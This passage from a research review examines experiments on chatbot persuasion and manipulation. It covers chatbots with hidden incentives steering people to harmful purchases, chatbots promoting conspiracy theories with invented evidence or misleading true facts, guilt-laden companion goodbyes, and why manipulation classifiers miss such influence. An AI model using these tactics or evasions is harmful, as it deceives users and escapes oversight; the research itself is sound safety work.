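The topic alone could produce a positive correlation. One American policy was to end federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. A chatbot arguing for that policy has reason to question whether people can trust the media, which fits the definition of making someone doubt their environment. Americans were also more likely than British or Indian participants to strengthen their policy beliefs.

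Suppose that 65% of Americans and 50% of everyone else strengthen their beliefs, whatever the chatbot writes, and that the cue appears in 40% of the American conversations and 10% of the others. With 100 people in each group:

| | Received the cue | Did not receive the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Americans whose belief strengthened | 26 of 40 | 39 of 60 |
| Others whose belief strengthened | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 |
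| Total | 31 of 50 (62%) | 84 of 150 (56%) |

The cue seems to raise the rate by 6 points even though it has no effect on anyone. Comparing only people who discussed the same policy with a chatbot on the same side would remove this problem, but not the differences between participants.

Some of the correlations may also be due to chance, since eight cues and four outcomes make 32 of them. King writes that certain tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes" and that this needs more research. The correlations are a reasonable guide to which cues to test next, but they don't show which ones influence people.

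### Differences between countries

Of the 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed statistically significant differences. The UK and the US were more alike, differing significantly on 5 of 12 outcomes, including all three that involved money.

In public policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs than British or American ones, but more likely to make both kinds of commitment. A researcher who compared countries by belief change alone would have concluded that the Indian participants were the hardest to influence in these domains, the opposite of what petitions and donations suggested.

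These comparisons don't show that the chatbot's influence differed between countries, because they combine all three groups, including people who only read cards. Suppose 30% of people in one country sign a petition after reading the cards and 40% sign after talking to the chatbot, while in another country 10% and 20% do. People sign more often in the first country, but the chatbot adds 10 points in both. To find out whether its effect varies, researchers would have to compare the gap between the chatbot and card groups across countries.

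The experiments also differed between countries. Participants in India discussed different policies from those in the UK and the US, and chose between different funds. The bonus in the policy task was $3, £3 or 180 rupees, so giving up a tenth of it meant a different sacrifice in each country. Some of the variation between countries may come from these details rather than from the participants.

Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing AI systems in every country and domain where people will use them. This is sensible even though the cause of the differences is uncertain, because a developer with only British results could not have predicted the Indian ones.

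## How beliefs change without manipulative wording

In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, the chatbot was persuasive even without instructions to manipulate. Other experiments suggest that the number of factual claims a chatbot makes, a hidden incentive, and false statements in an ordinary tone can also change people's beliefs. Classifiers for guilt appeals or false urgency aren't designed to detect any of these.

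### Packing in facts

The largest experiments on this question are in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. Each chatbot received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to present plenty of facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, draw out the participant's views before arguing, or show that similar people agreed, which is close to the conformity cue on Akbulut and colleagues' list.

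Chatbots given the facts instruction moved opinions 10.6 points more than the control group, compared with 8.3 points for the plain instruction. No other instruction beat the plain one by more than 1.4 points. The instructions to appeal to moral values and to draw out the participant's views both did worse than the plain one.

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, the average number of claims correlated at 0.77 with persuasion, with a wide interval (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight instructions to compare. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. In a separate analysis of every condition in the study, including different models and training methods, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the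 explainable differences in persuasion.

The facts instruction may also have made replies longer or more confident, so the number of claims may not be the only reason it worked.

The facts instruction also made replies less accurate. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the facts instruction and 78% with the others. But the chatbot made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts instruction and fewer than 10 without it. That is roughly 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims, compared with at most 8 and 2. Participants received more of both, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

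Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether lying makes AI more persuasive by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information. The model was no more persuasive than when given the ordinary instruction to use facts. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak.

A chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average chatbot in the study. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual participant added only about 0.4 points.

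*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Later researchers cite the experiment as further evidence that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying relevant facts.

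A reply full of statistics would not normally contain any of the eight cues. But Hackenburg and colleagues don't report how often their chatbots used them, so in some of the fact-filled conversations the chatbots may also have appealed to fear or guilt.

### A hidden incentive without a list of tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether a chatbot with a covert goal becomes more influential when it also has a list of psychological tactics. The 233 participants made hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might look cheap but require a subscription that eventually took the buyer over budget.

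Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the chatbot was neutral. A second had a hidden incentive to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same incentive plus a list of established manipulation strategies.

| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and list of strategies |
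|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the hidden incentive), but the gap is large either way.

The hidden incentive clearly mattered. The evidence that the list of strategies added nothing is weaker, because the groups were small. For purchases, the reported percentages imply about 38 people per version, each making three decisions, so the 1.8-point difference between the last two columns has a margin of error of at least 13 points.

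The second chatbot's wording may also have been manipulative. It was instructed to consider the user's emotions and the weaknesses associated with their personality, then choose a strategy. It could have come up with flattery or guilt on its own, but Sabour and colleagues report strategy use only for the chatbot that was given the list. Their experiment suggests that a developer can build a manipulative chatbot without knowing any manipulation techniques, but it doesn't show that the chatbot avoided those techniques.

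The third chatbot's chosen strategies are also a problem for cue classifiers. It used guilt in 2.4% of replies about purchases and 5.1% of those about emotional problems, and urgency in 3.0% and 0.3% respectively. Its most common strategy for emotional problems, in 45.8% of replies, was "pleasure induction", which appeals to positive feelings, and none of Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues covers it.

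Having the list may even have made the chatbot's ulterior motive easier to notice. When Sabour and colleagues asked for general feedback on the purchase conversations, 28.9% of people who had talked to the third chatbot mentioned signs of such a motive, compared with 13.2% for the second chatbot and none for the neutral one. Those percentages represent only about 11 and 5 people, in groups of 38.

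### False explanations in an ordinary tone

A chatbot can also mislead people by presenting false claims as plain information. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), for a total of 11,780 observations. After each rating, they received honest or deceptive feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. Some participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

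Adding an explanation to a wrong label lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72 points and raised belief in false ones by a further 0.32 points.

Danry and colleagues found no significant differences between the deceptive and honest explanations in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity. There were only 28 explanations of each kind, so the comparison could have missed small differences. A cue classifier might pick up features that these four measures ignore, but there is no obvious reason it would flag a calm, false sentence about vaccine production.

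Danry and colleagues' main result is that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, but they measured absolute shift, and deceptive feedback can usually move a rating further. If someone already rates a true headline at 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only 1 point, while a deceptive one can lower it by 3. Deceptive explanations could therefore produce larger changes even if people found them less convincing. The comparison between wrong labels with and without explanations doesn't have this problem.

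### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, found that talking with a chatbot could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. This could mean that chatbots are good at spreading the truth, or just that they are good at arguing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tried to find out by having chatbots argue both for and against conspiracy theories.

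The four experiments had 3,996 American participants. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or against it. The chatbots were allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

| Chatbot | Belief change when it argued for the theory | Belief change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
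|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, the chatbots were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Debunking produced more large changes in belief, moving 16% of people by 40 points or more in the first experiment, compared with 7% for promotion. A seventh chatbot, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

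Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it almost two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but hardly affected its debunking. Some of the reduction came from conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory at all. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect through what Costello and colleagues call paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a chatbot can list real government secrets and leave the listener to conclude that the theory is probably true as well. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little wrong.

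A cue classifier might flag some of these conversations, partly because of their subject. A conspiracy theory, like the policy on NPR and PBS, gives a chatbot reason to question trusted sources of information, so the classifier might also flag an accurate description of a real cover-up.

The fourth experiment added a measure closer to behaviour. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that share by less than 9 points with every chatbot, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

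### Why the size of a change can't identify manipulation

In the first of these experiments, the chatbot that misled people and the one that corrected them would get almost the same efficacy score.

Costello and colleagues could judge whether the chatbot's influence was harmful because they could check the conspiracy theories that participants chose, and 91% of them were false. Most political questions can't be checked this way. If a chatbot makes someone more favourable to a wealth tax, people who disagree about wealth taxes will probably disagree about whether the influence was harmful.

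### Deliberative polls as a standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing a chatbot's influence with that of a process which people on both sides of an issue might accept as fair. It uses the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. They then ask for everyone's views again.

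The comparison has four steps:

1. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recorded how much average support for each proposal had changed during the poll.
2. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one at random to a topic and to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed the topic with the chatbot, and the rest talked to it about travel.
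3. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, which gave an average change for each proposal.
4. The researchers tested whether the proposals that gained support in the polls were also the ones that gained support after the chatbot conversations.

An invented example with four proposals shows what this adds to a measure of size:

| Change in average support | Deliberative poll | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
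|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Proposal 2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Proposal 3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Proposal 4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average size of change | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with the poll | | 0.82 | −0.82 |

Both chatbots have the same amount of influence, but A mostly moves people the way deliberation did and B moves them the opposite way.

In the real data, the changes after chatbot conversations were positively and significantly associated with the changes in the polls, both for the proposals on American politics (*p* = 0.02) and for those on how AI chatbots should behave (*p* = 0.01). The association was not significant among people who had talked about travel, so using a chatbot doesn't seem to explain the result on its own. However, the travel group was only a third as large, which made its averages noisier and any association harder to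 detect.

The six chatbots had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some of them as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

One difference was that deliberation had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations barely changed it (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than fellow citizens to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. Average opinion can evidently move in the same direction as in a deliberative poll through a different process.

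### Objections to the standard

Hewitt and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing material, and no choice is perfectly neutral. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. Finally, a chatbot might draw on information that the citizens in a poll lacked, and disagreeing with the poll would then count in its favour.

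They also advise developers not to train chatbots to match the polls, because a chatbot could learn to produce the same changes in opinion by any method that worked, including flattery.

A correlation over 65 proposals can also stay high despite a serious problem with one of them. If a chatbot matched the polls perfectly except for pushing people the wrong way on a single proposal of typical size, its correlation would fall only from 1 to about 0.97. That proposal could be the one that matters most to the company that built the chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one, especially where the company stands to gain, which seems essential.

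The experiment also included no chatbot set up to manipulate people. The six chatbots' only instruction was not to reveal their names. To test whether the benchmark can detect bad influence, researchers would need to run it on a chatbot with a hidden incentive and check whether the chatbot's score gets worse.

Even if the benchmark passed that test, it would apply only to public policy. Deliberative polls can't be used to determine how much a lonely person should rely on a chatbot, or which fitness tracker a shopper should buy.

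### Other tests

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether people are closer to it after the conversation. They can do this with the headlines in Danry and colleagues' study and the purchases in Sabour and colleagues' study, which each had a best option. The chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories clearly fail this test. But a chatbot that frightened someone into a true belief would pass, so the test is better at detecting bad outcomes than bad methods.

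Checking the chatbot's claims for accuracy is a different test from checking its wording for manipulation, and can give a different result. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, its claims in favour of conspiracy theories averaged 85.6 out of 100 for accuracy, but they still increased people's belief in theories that were nearly all false.

**Endorsement after disclosure.** If manipulation depends on hiding something, researchers can reveal it and see whether the person still holds the new belief. Good evidence is still a reason to hold the belief after the disclosure, but trust in the chatbot as a neutral adviser may not be.

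In Costello and colleagues' debriefing, participants who had talked to a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory learned that it might have used false information, then had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted its claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points during the debriefing, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunking chatbot also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of the debunking persisted.

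That is the hoped-for pattern, but the debriefing combined disclosure of the chatbot's goal with a second conversation that argued against the theory. Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories typically lower belief by 11 points or more, which could explain why belief ended up below its starting level. In a cleaner experiment, one group would learn only the chatbot's goal, another would receive only the rebuttal, and a third would receive neither before giving a final rating.

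Disclosure can also give misleading results. People may reject a sound argument because they resent having been steered, or keep a false belief because they have forgotten where it came from. Running the same test with a chatbot that used only good evidence would show how much belief people give up out of resentment alone.

Asking people what they thought of a chatbot isn't enough if they haven't been told its goal. About 87% of Sabour and colleagues' participants found the chatbot with the hidden incentive helpful. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people thought the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories was more collaborative and made stronger arguments than the one that debunked them.

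Rational persuasion should work less well when the reasons are bad, so researchers can make the reasons worse and see whether the effect shrinks. Danry and colleagues' data allow a version of this test, because some of their deceptive explanations wouldn't logically support the label even if they were true. For false headlines, these explanations produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower than the logically valid ones did, but for true headlines the difference was not significant.

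People may therefore notice some gaps in an argument, but they are worse at noticing false premises. They usually can't check a statistic during a conversation, so an invented one may work as well as a real one. A person who draws a sensible conclusion from invented evidence has still been deceived, even though nothing bypassed their reasoning. So this test would need to be combined with checks that the evidence was true and that the chatbot left out nothing important.

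## When manipulative wording does not change beliefs

When a classifier correctly flags a message as manipulative but nobody's mind changes, it may be because the reader noticed what the chatbot was doing. Smith and colleagues measured how much this matters in an experiment with 488 Americans, using the warning interface for which they had abandoned a classifier. A chatbot secretly tried to steer every participant toward a harmful belief, and about half of them saw labels naming its tactics.

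### Naming the tactics

The experiment with this interface, called DISARM, went as follows:

1. Each participant rated eight statements from 0 to 100, along with her confidence in each rating. These statements had produced the largest belief shifts in Shen and colleagues' study.
2. The software offered her two to four topics on which her belief and confidence were lowest, and she picked the one she would be most likely to ask a chatbot about.
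3. She sent between seven and ten messages to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which planned each reply around at most one tactic and one hidden incentive. If she asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge her toward high-risk decisions.
4. If she was in the group with labels, a notice after the third reply warned her that the chatbot could be manipulative. Every reply that used a tactic then carried a tag for the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might work on her and described the hidden incentive.
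5. She rated the statement and her confidence again.

| | No labels (250 people) | Labels (238 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the chatbot's aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Average rise in confidence | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Plan to act on some of the advice (1 to 7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

The labels reduced the shift by 12 points (95% interval about 8 to 16 points; *d* = 0.50). They had no detectable effect on how confident people were in their views.

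The chatbot had the same instructions in both groups, so the difference came from what the participants knew. A difference of this size accounts for about 6% of the variation in belief shifts, and a classifier given only the chatbot's replies cannot directly predict that part.

The chatbot was instructed to back off when a participant resisted, so people who saw labels and pushed back may have received fewer tactics afterwards. The first three replies came before any label and should have been similar on average in both groups, but milder later replies could explain part of the 12-point difference. Comparing the chatbot's plans in the two groups would show how much milder those later replies were.

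Regression to the mean could also account for part of the shift in both groups, because the software picked topics on which participants had given low ratings. If it added 3 points to each group, the chatbot moved people by about 12 points without labels and hardly at all with them. The 12-point difference between the groups would stay the same, but Smith and colleagues' figure of 78% less belief shift with labels would be too low.

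The labels may have worked by helping people recognise manipulation, but they may just have made people distrust the chatbot, since participants who saw them also rated it as less capable and its advice as less accurate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to put the same labels on an honest chatbot. If false warnings also made people ignore good advice, the labels would have a drawback that this experiment couldn't detect.

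Some participants may also have moved the slider less because they guessed that the labels were supposed to protect them. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth reported an average bound on demand effects of 0.13 standard deviations, which would explain about a quarter of the difference.

The labels were also unusually accurate because the software took them from the chatbot's own plan, whereas a classifier would sometimes label the wrong replies or miss a tactic. Each person had only one conversation, so the experiment can't show whether people would start to ignore labels they saw every day.

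Other research suggests that disclosure doesn't always help. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. DISARM gave people more than a disclosure, including explanations and a summary of the whole conversation, but the experiment didn't test which features mattered.

### Recognition and reactance

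The persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, offers one explanation of why recognising a tactic might weaken it. People learn over time how persuaders work and what they want. Someone who recognises a tactic can treat the message as an attempt to influence her and discount it. The customer who had heard the ten-minute warranty offer before used this kind of knowledge, and DISARM supplied it to people who might not have had it.

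Reactance is a stronger response. In the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory, people who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose try to reassert it, for instance by getting angry, refusing or withdrawing. Both hidden tactics and open demands can provoke reactance.

The two theories predict different results for a guilt appeal that fails. A reader who merely discounts the appeal should keep about the same belief, while one who resents it may move away from the position the chatbot argues for, making the appeal worse than saying nothing. Either response could weaken the relation between manipulative cues and persuasion.

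Blatant tactics may be especially easy to discount. Before the main experiment, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of DISARM. The chatbot was often so obvious that they recognised the manipulation without help, so the researchers made it subtler. Blatant wording is probably also the easiest for a classifier to flag. If so, the messages with the highest manipulation scores could include many that readers recognise and discount.

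### Goodbyes that make people angry

People can also change their behaviour while resisting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six fixed replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

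A neutral reply wished them a calm and peaceful day. The most effective of the five manipulative replies used the fear of missing out: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Another implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these five replies or a plainer neutral one and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

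| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Negative reactions among people who wrote back | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | Not coded | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 4.1% | 43.0 |
| Physical restraint ("No, you're not going") | 1.59 | 32.6% | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 10.9% | 60.2 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 6.4% | 47.9 |
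| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 20.8% | 70.0 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. But the researchers coded 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. Some told the chatbot off, and a company that measured only engagement would count those complaints as successes. In the researchers' analysis, anger helped explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which fits short, irritated replies.

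Anger was not randomly assigned, so its role is less certain than the effect of the replies. Participants also rated their feelings only after the conversation, when those who had argued with Jessie might have remembered being angrier.

The hook kept people longest and provoked the least hostility, yet a classifier for Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues might well not flag it. "Please don't leave, I need you!" looks like a textbook appeal to guilt, but it produced the fewest extra messages of the five replies. The researchers tested only one sentence per tactic, so this ranking may not apply to other guilt appeals or hooks.

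The hook seems to work even without a relationship. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, it was as effective after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. It made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

### Simulated users may not push back

Researchers who use language models to play the user may miss this kind of backlash. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses written rules to make simulated listeners more resistant when a persuader gives orders or repeats an argument. According to the paper, ordinary role-play instructions don't reliably produce such gradual changes.

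In *CogManip*, GPT-4o played the user in 13,000 conversations, and a GPT-4o judge scored both the chatbot's manipulation and the user's resistance. When scores were averaged by model and scenario type, the correlation between the two was −0.89, so higher manipulation scores went with lower resistance scores. Emotional blackmail had one of the strongest correlations with resistance, at −0.81.

That contrasts sharply with the negative correlations that Akbulut and colleagues found between guilt appeals and belief change in real people. But the CogManip figures combine two scores from the same judge, which may have scored a user as giving in partly because the chatbot was being manipulative. Averaging over 200 conversations at a time also removes most of the individual variation that makes real people's reactions hard to predict.

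### When resistance brings out the cue

Guilt appeals may also correlate negatively with belief change only because chatbots use them more often on people who were already hard to persuade. This would be confounding, where a third factor, here the person's resistance, affects both the wording and the outcome.

Suppose a chatbot talks to 200 receptive people and 200 resistant ones, and a guilt appeal raises the chance of persuading a receptive person from 60% to 65% and a resistant person from 10% to 15%. The chatbot seldom needs guilt with receptive people, so it makes the appeal to only 10% of them, compared with 50% of the resistant people.

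| | Persuaded with the guilt appeal | Persuaded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive people | 13 of 20 (65%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |
| Resistant people | 15 of 100 (15%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Everyone | 28 of 120 (23%) | 118 of 280 (42%) |

The guilt appeal makes persuasion more likely in both groups, yet in the combined figures it seems to cut the chance almost in half, and its correlation with persuasion is −0.18. A classifier that detected every guilt appeal would still produce these figures, because the result comes from who received the appeals.

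Confounding could produce this pattern only if resistant people change their minds less and chatbots use more cues on them. There is some support for the first condition. Among the participants who saw DISARM's labels, those who went along with the chatbot in a larger share of their messages shifted further toward its aim (*r* = 0.28). Smith and colleagues point out that people who were harder to persuade from the start may also have pushed back more.

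Comparing equally resistant people would remove the confounding, but only if researchers measure resistance before the cue appears. Suppose a woman is open to an idea until a guilt appeal annoys her, so she argues with the chatbot and keeps her original belief. If researchers classed her as resistant because of her later messages, they would attribute to her personality a reaction that the guilt appeal caused. If they then compared her only with other resistant people, they would miss some of the backlash.

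In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants in 255 conversations with GPT-5 reported their belief before, during and after the conversation. Researchers can use such ratings to check whether a person was already resisting when the cue appeared. They still can't rule out other differences between people who received the cue and people who did not.

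### Do chatbots press harder when people resist?

These studies provide no direct evidence that a chatbot used more manipulative cues because a real person resisted, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

How chatbots respond to a refusal depends heavily on the model. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined 17 chatbots in conversations where a user with suicidal thoughts kept declining suggestions to seek outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped suggesting it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept suggesting it through an average of 9.94 refusals. Repeating a helpline number isn't manipulation, and may be the right thing to do. But if models differ as much when they are trying to persuade someone, confounding could be severe for one chatbot and absent for another.

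People's arguments can also change a model's responses. In the debates between people and language models in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), logical arguments did so 41% of the time. Smith and colleagues' chatbot had explicit instructions to back off.

In simulated conversations, Liu and colleagues found that when the persuading models were told the target's personality, they used more manipulative emotional appeals on emotionally sensitive targets than on resilient ones, with average scores of 1.80 and 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 2. This would produce the opposite bias if sensitive people are also easier to persuade, making emotional appeals look more effective than they are. In the guilt example, suppose the chatbot used the appeal on 50% of receptive people and 10% of resistant ones. It would then persuade 57% of the people who received the appeal and 28% of the others. The appeal would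 appear to increase persuasion by 29 points, although its real effect is 5 points.

In CogManip's four-turn conversations, emotional blackmail and attempts to create dependency appeared mainly in the later turns. This is at best weak evidence that the models were reacting to resistance, because the analysis by turn doesn't separate users who had resisted from those who had not. The models may instead tend to turn to emotion late in a conversation regardless of what the user writes.

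Simulations could test this more directly by varying how the user responds. Akbulut and colleagues gave their simulated users either low or high resistance, but they break down cue rates only by the chatbot's instructions, not by resistance. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) crossed 40 advice-seeking Reddit posts with 15 styles of user response, five models and two sets of instructions, for 6,000 conversations. This design lets researchers compare a model's tactics on the same topic when only the user's style differs. Simulation is more useful here than for measuring belief change, because the behaviour being measured is the chatbot's. However, simulated users may not resist the way real people do.

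### Assigning the cue at random

Researchers can avoid the confounding by randomizing who receives the cue. At a fixed point in the conversation, software would add either a guilt appeal or a neutral sentence of similar length to the chatbot's reply. The two groups would be equally resistant on average before that point, and neither the chatbot nor the participant would influence who got the guilt appeal. Any later pushback would count as part of the appeal's effect.

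In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the chatbot determined when each cue was used. Shen and colleagues' random menus gave the researchers more control over the cues, but GPT-4o could ignore the menus.

De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned the wording itself, so their experiment is the clearest evidence so far that manipulative sentences from a chatbot can change what people do. However, their neutral reply was a complete goodbye, while most of the manipulative replies left something unfinished or invited an answer. People might also have stayed if the chatbot had offered an ordinary piece of information before they left. Adding a neutral reply with a harmless reason to continue would help separate the effect of manipulation from that of an open question. The experiment also measured time and messages, so it can't show whether such wording changes beliefs.

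In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of AI responses across 12 tasks for each of 120 people. Some responses were neutral, and others used authority, emotional urgency, the example of other people or an appeal to do good. They balanced the order of the conditions across participants, so the wording didn't depend on whether a person resisted.

The manipulative responses scored between 0.46 and 0.58 on an index of vulnerability, with authority scoring highest, while the neutral ones scored 0.22. But the index combines compliance, trust and emotional reactions. A response that upset people without persuading them could therefore raise the score, and a high score might even reflect backlash.

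The paper's statistics also need checking. It gives the correlation between the intensity of manipulation and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. It also reports an effect size equivalent to 41% of the relevant variance, but its test statistic implies 19%.

An experiment on beliefs would need many more people, because one sentence in a long conversation probably has a small effect. If belief shifts have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in Shen and colleagues' study, researchers would need about 850 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. Testing all eight cues against one shared control group would take roughly 7,600 people, and more if the researchers corrected for making eight comparisons. That 7,600 is fewer than the 10,101 people in Akbulut and colleagues' study, but detecting a 1-point effect would take nine times that 7,600.

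## How to validate a manipulation classifier against human outcomes

An experiment that randomises a guilt appeal can show whether that appeal changes minds. A developer who plans to rely on a classifier also needs to know whether its scores match what happened to people. The following procedure would test that:

1. Write down what the score is for and which decision depends on it.
2. Compare the classifier's labels with those of people who know the chatbot's hidden incentive, using conversations like the ones it will monitor.
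3. Run an experiment that assigns people at random to a persuasive chatbot or a control conversation. Measure beliefs before and after, and at least one behavioural outcome.
4. Fix the classifier's prompt, model version and threshold, then score every transcript without looking at the outcomes.
5. Check whether the scores improve on a forecast from simpler information, such as each person's starting rating and the topic.
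6. Repeat the test on subjects, countries and chatbots that played no part in building the classifier.
7. Publish the result with its margin of error, whether or not it meets the standard that the researchers chose in advance.

The purpose comes first because each use of a score needs different evidence.

| Use of the score | Example of a claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting attempts | This reply contains a guilt appeal. | Labels from people who know the relevant facts |
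| Ranking models | The new version changes users' beliefs more than the old one. | Measured effects on people for many models or versions |
| Forecasting harm | This conversation probably left the user worse off. | Measured changes for each person, and a reason to think the change was against her interests |

Good labels are enough for detecting manipulation attempts and for ranking models by how often these occur. A developer who makes claims about the effects of manipulation needs experiments with people.

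### Construct and criterion validity

*Construct validity* is how well a measure reflects what it is supposed to measure. A manipulation classifier that mostly reacts to swearing has poor construct validity, even if its scores are consistent. Psychologists have long had to ask what their questionnaires measure, because they can't observe personality traits directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) credits the idea of construct validity to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and applies it to tests of AI systems.

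*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a score agrees with the real outcome it is meant to stand for, such as measured belief change. A classifier that found every guilt appeal would have good construct validity for guilt appeals, but no criterion validity for belief change if guilt appeals never changed anyone's mind.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. Any definition of manipulation would also be contested.

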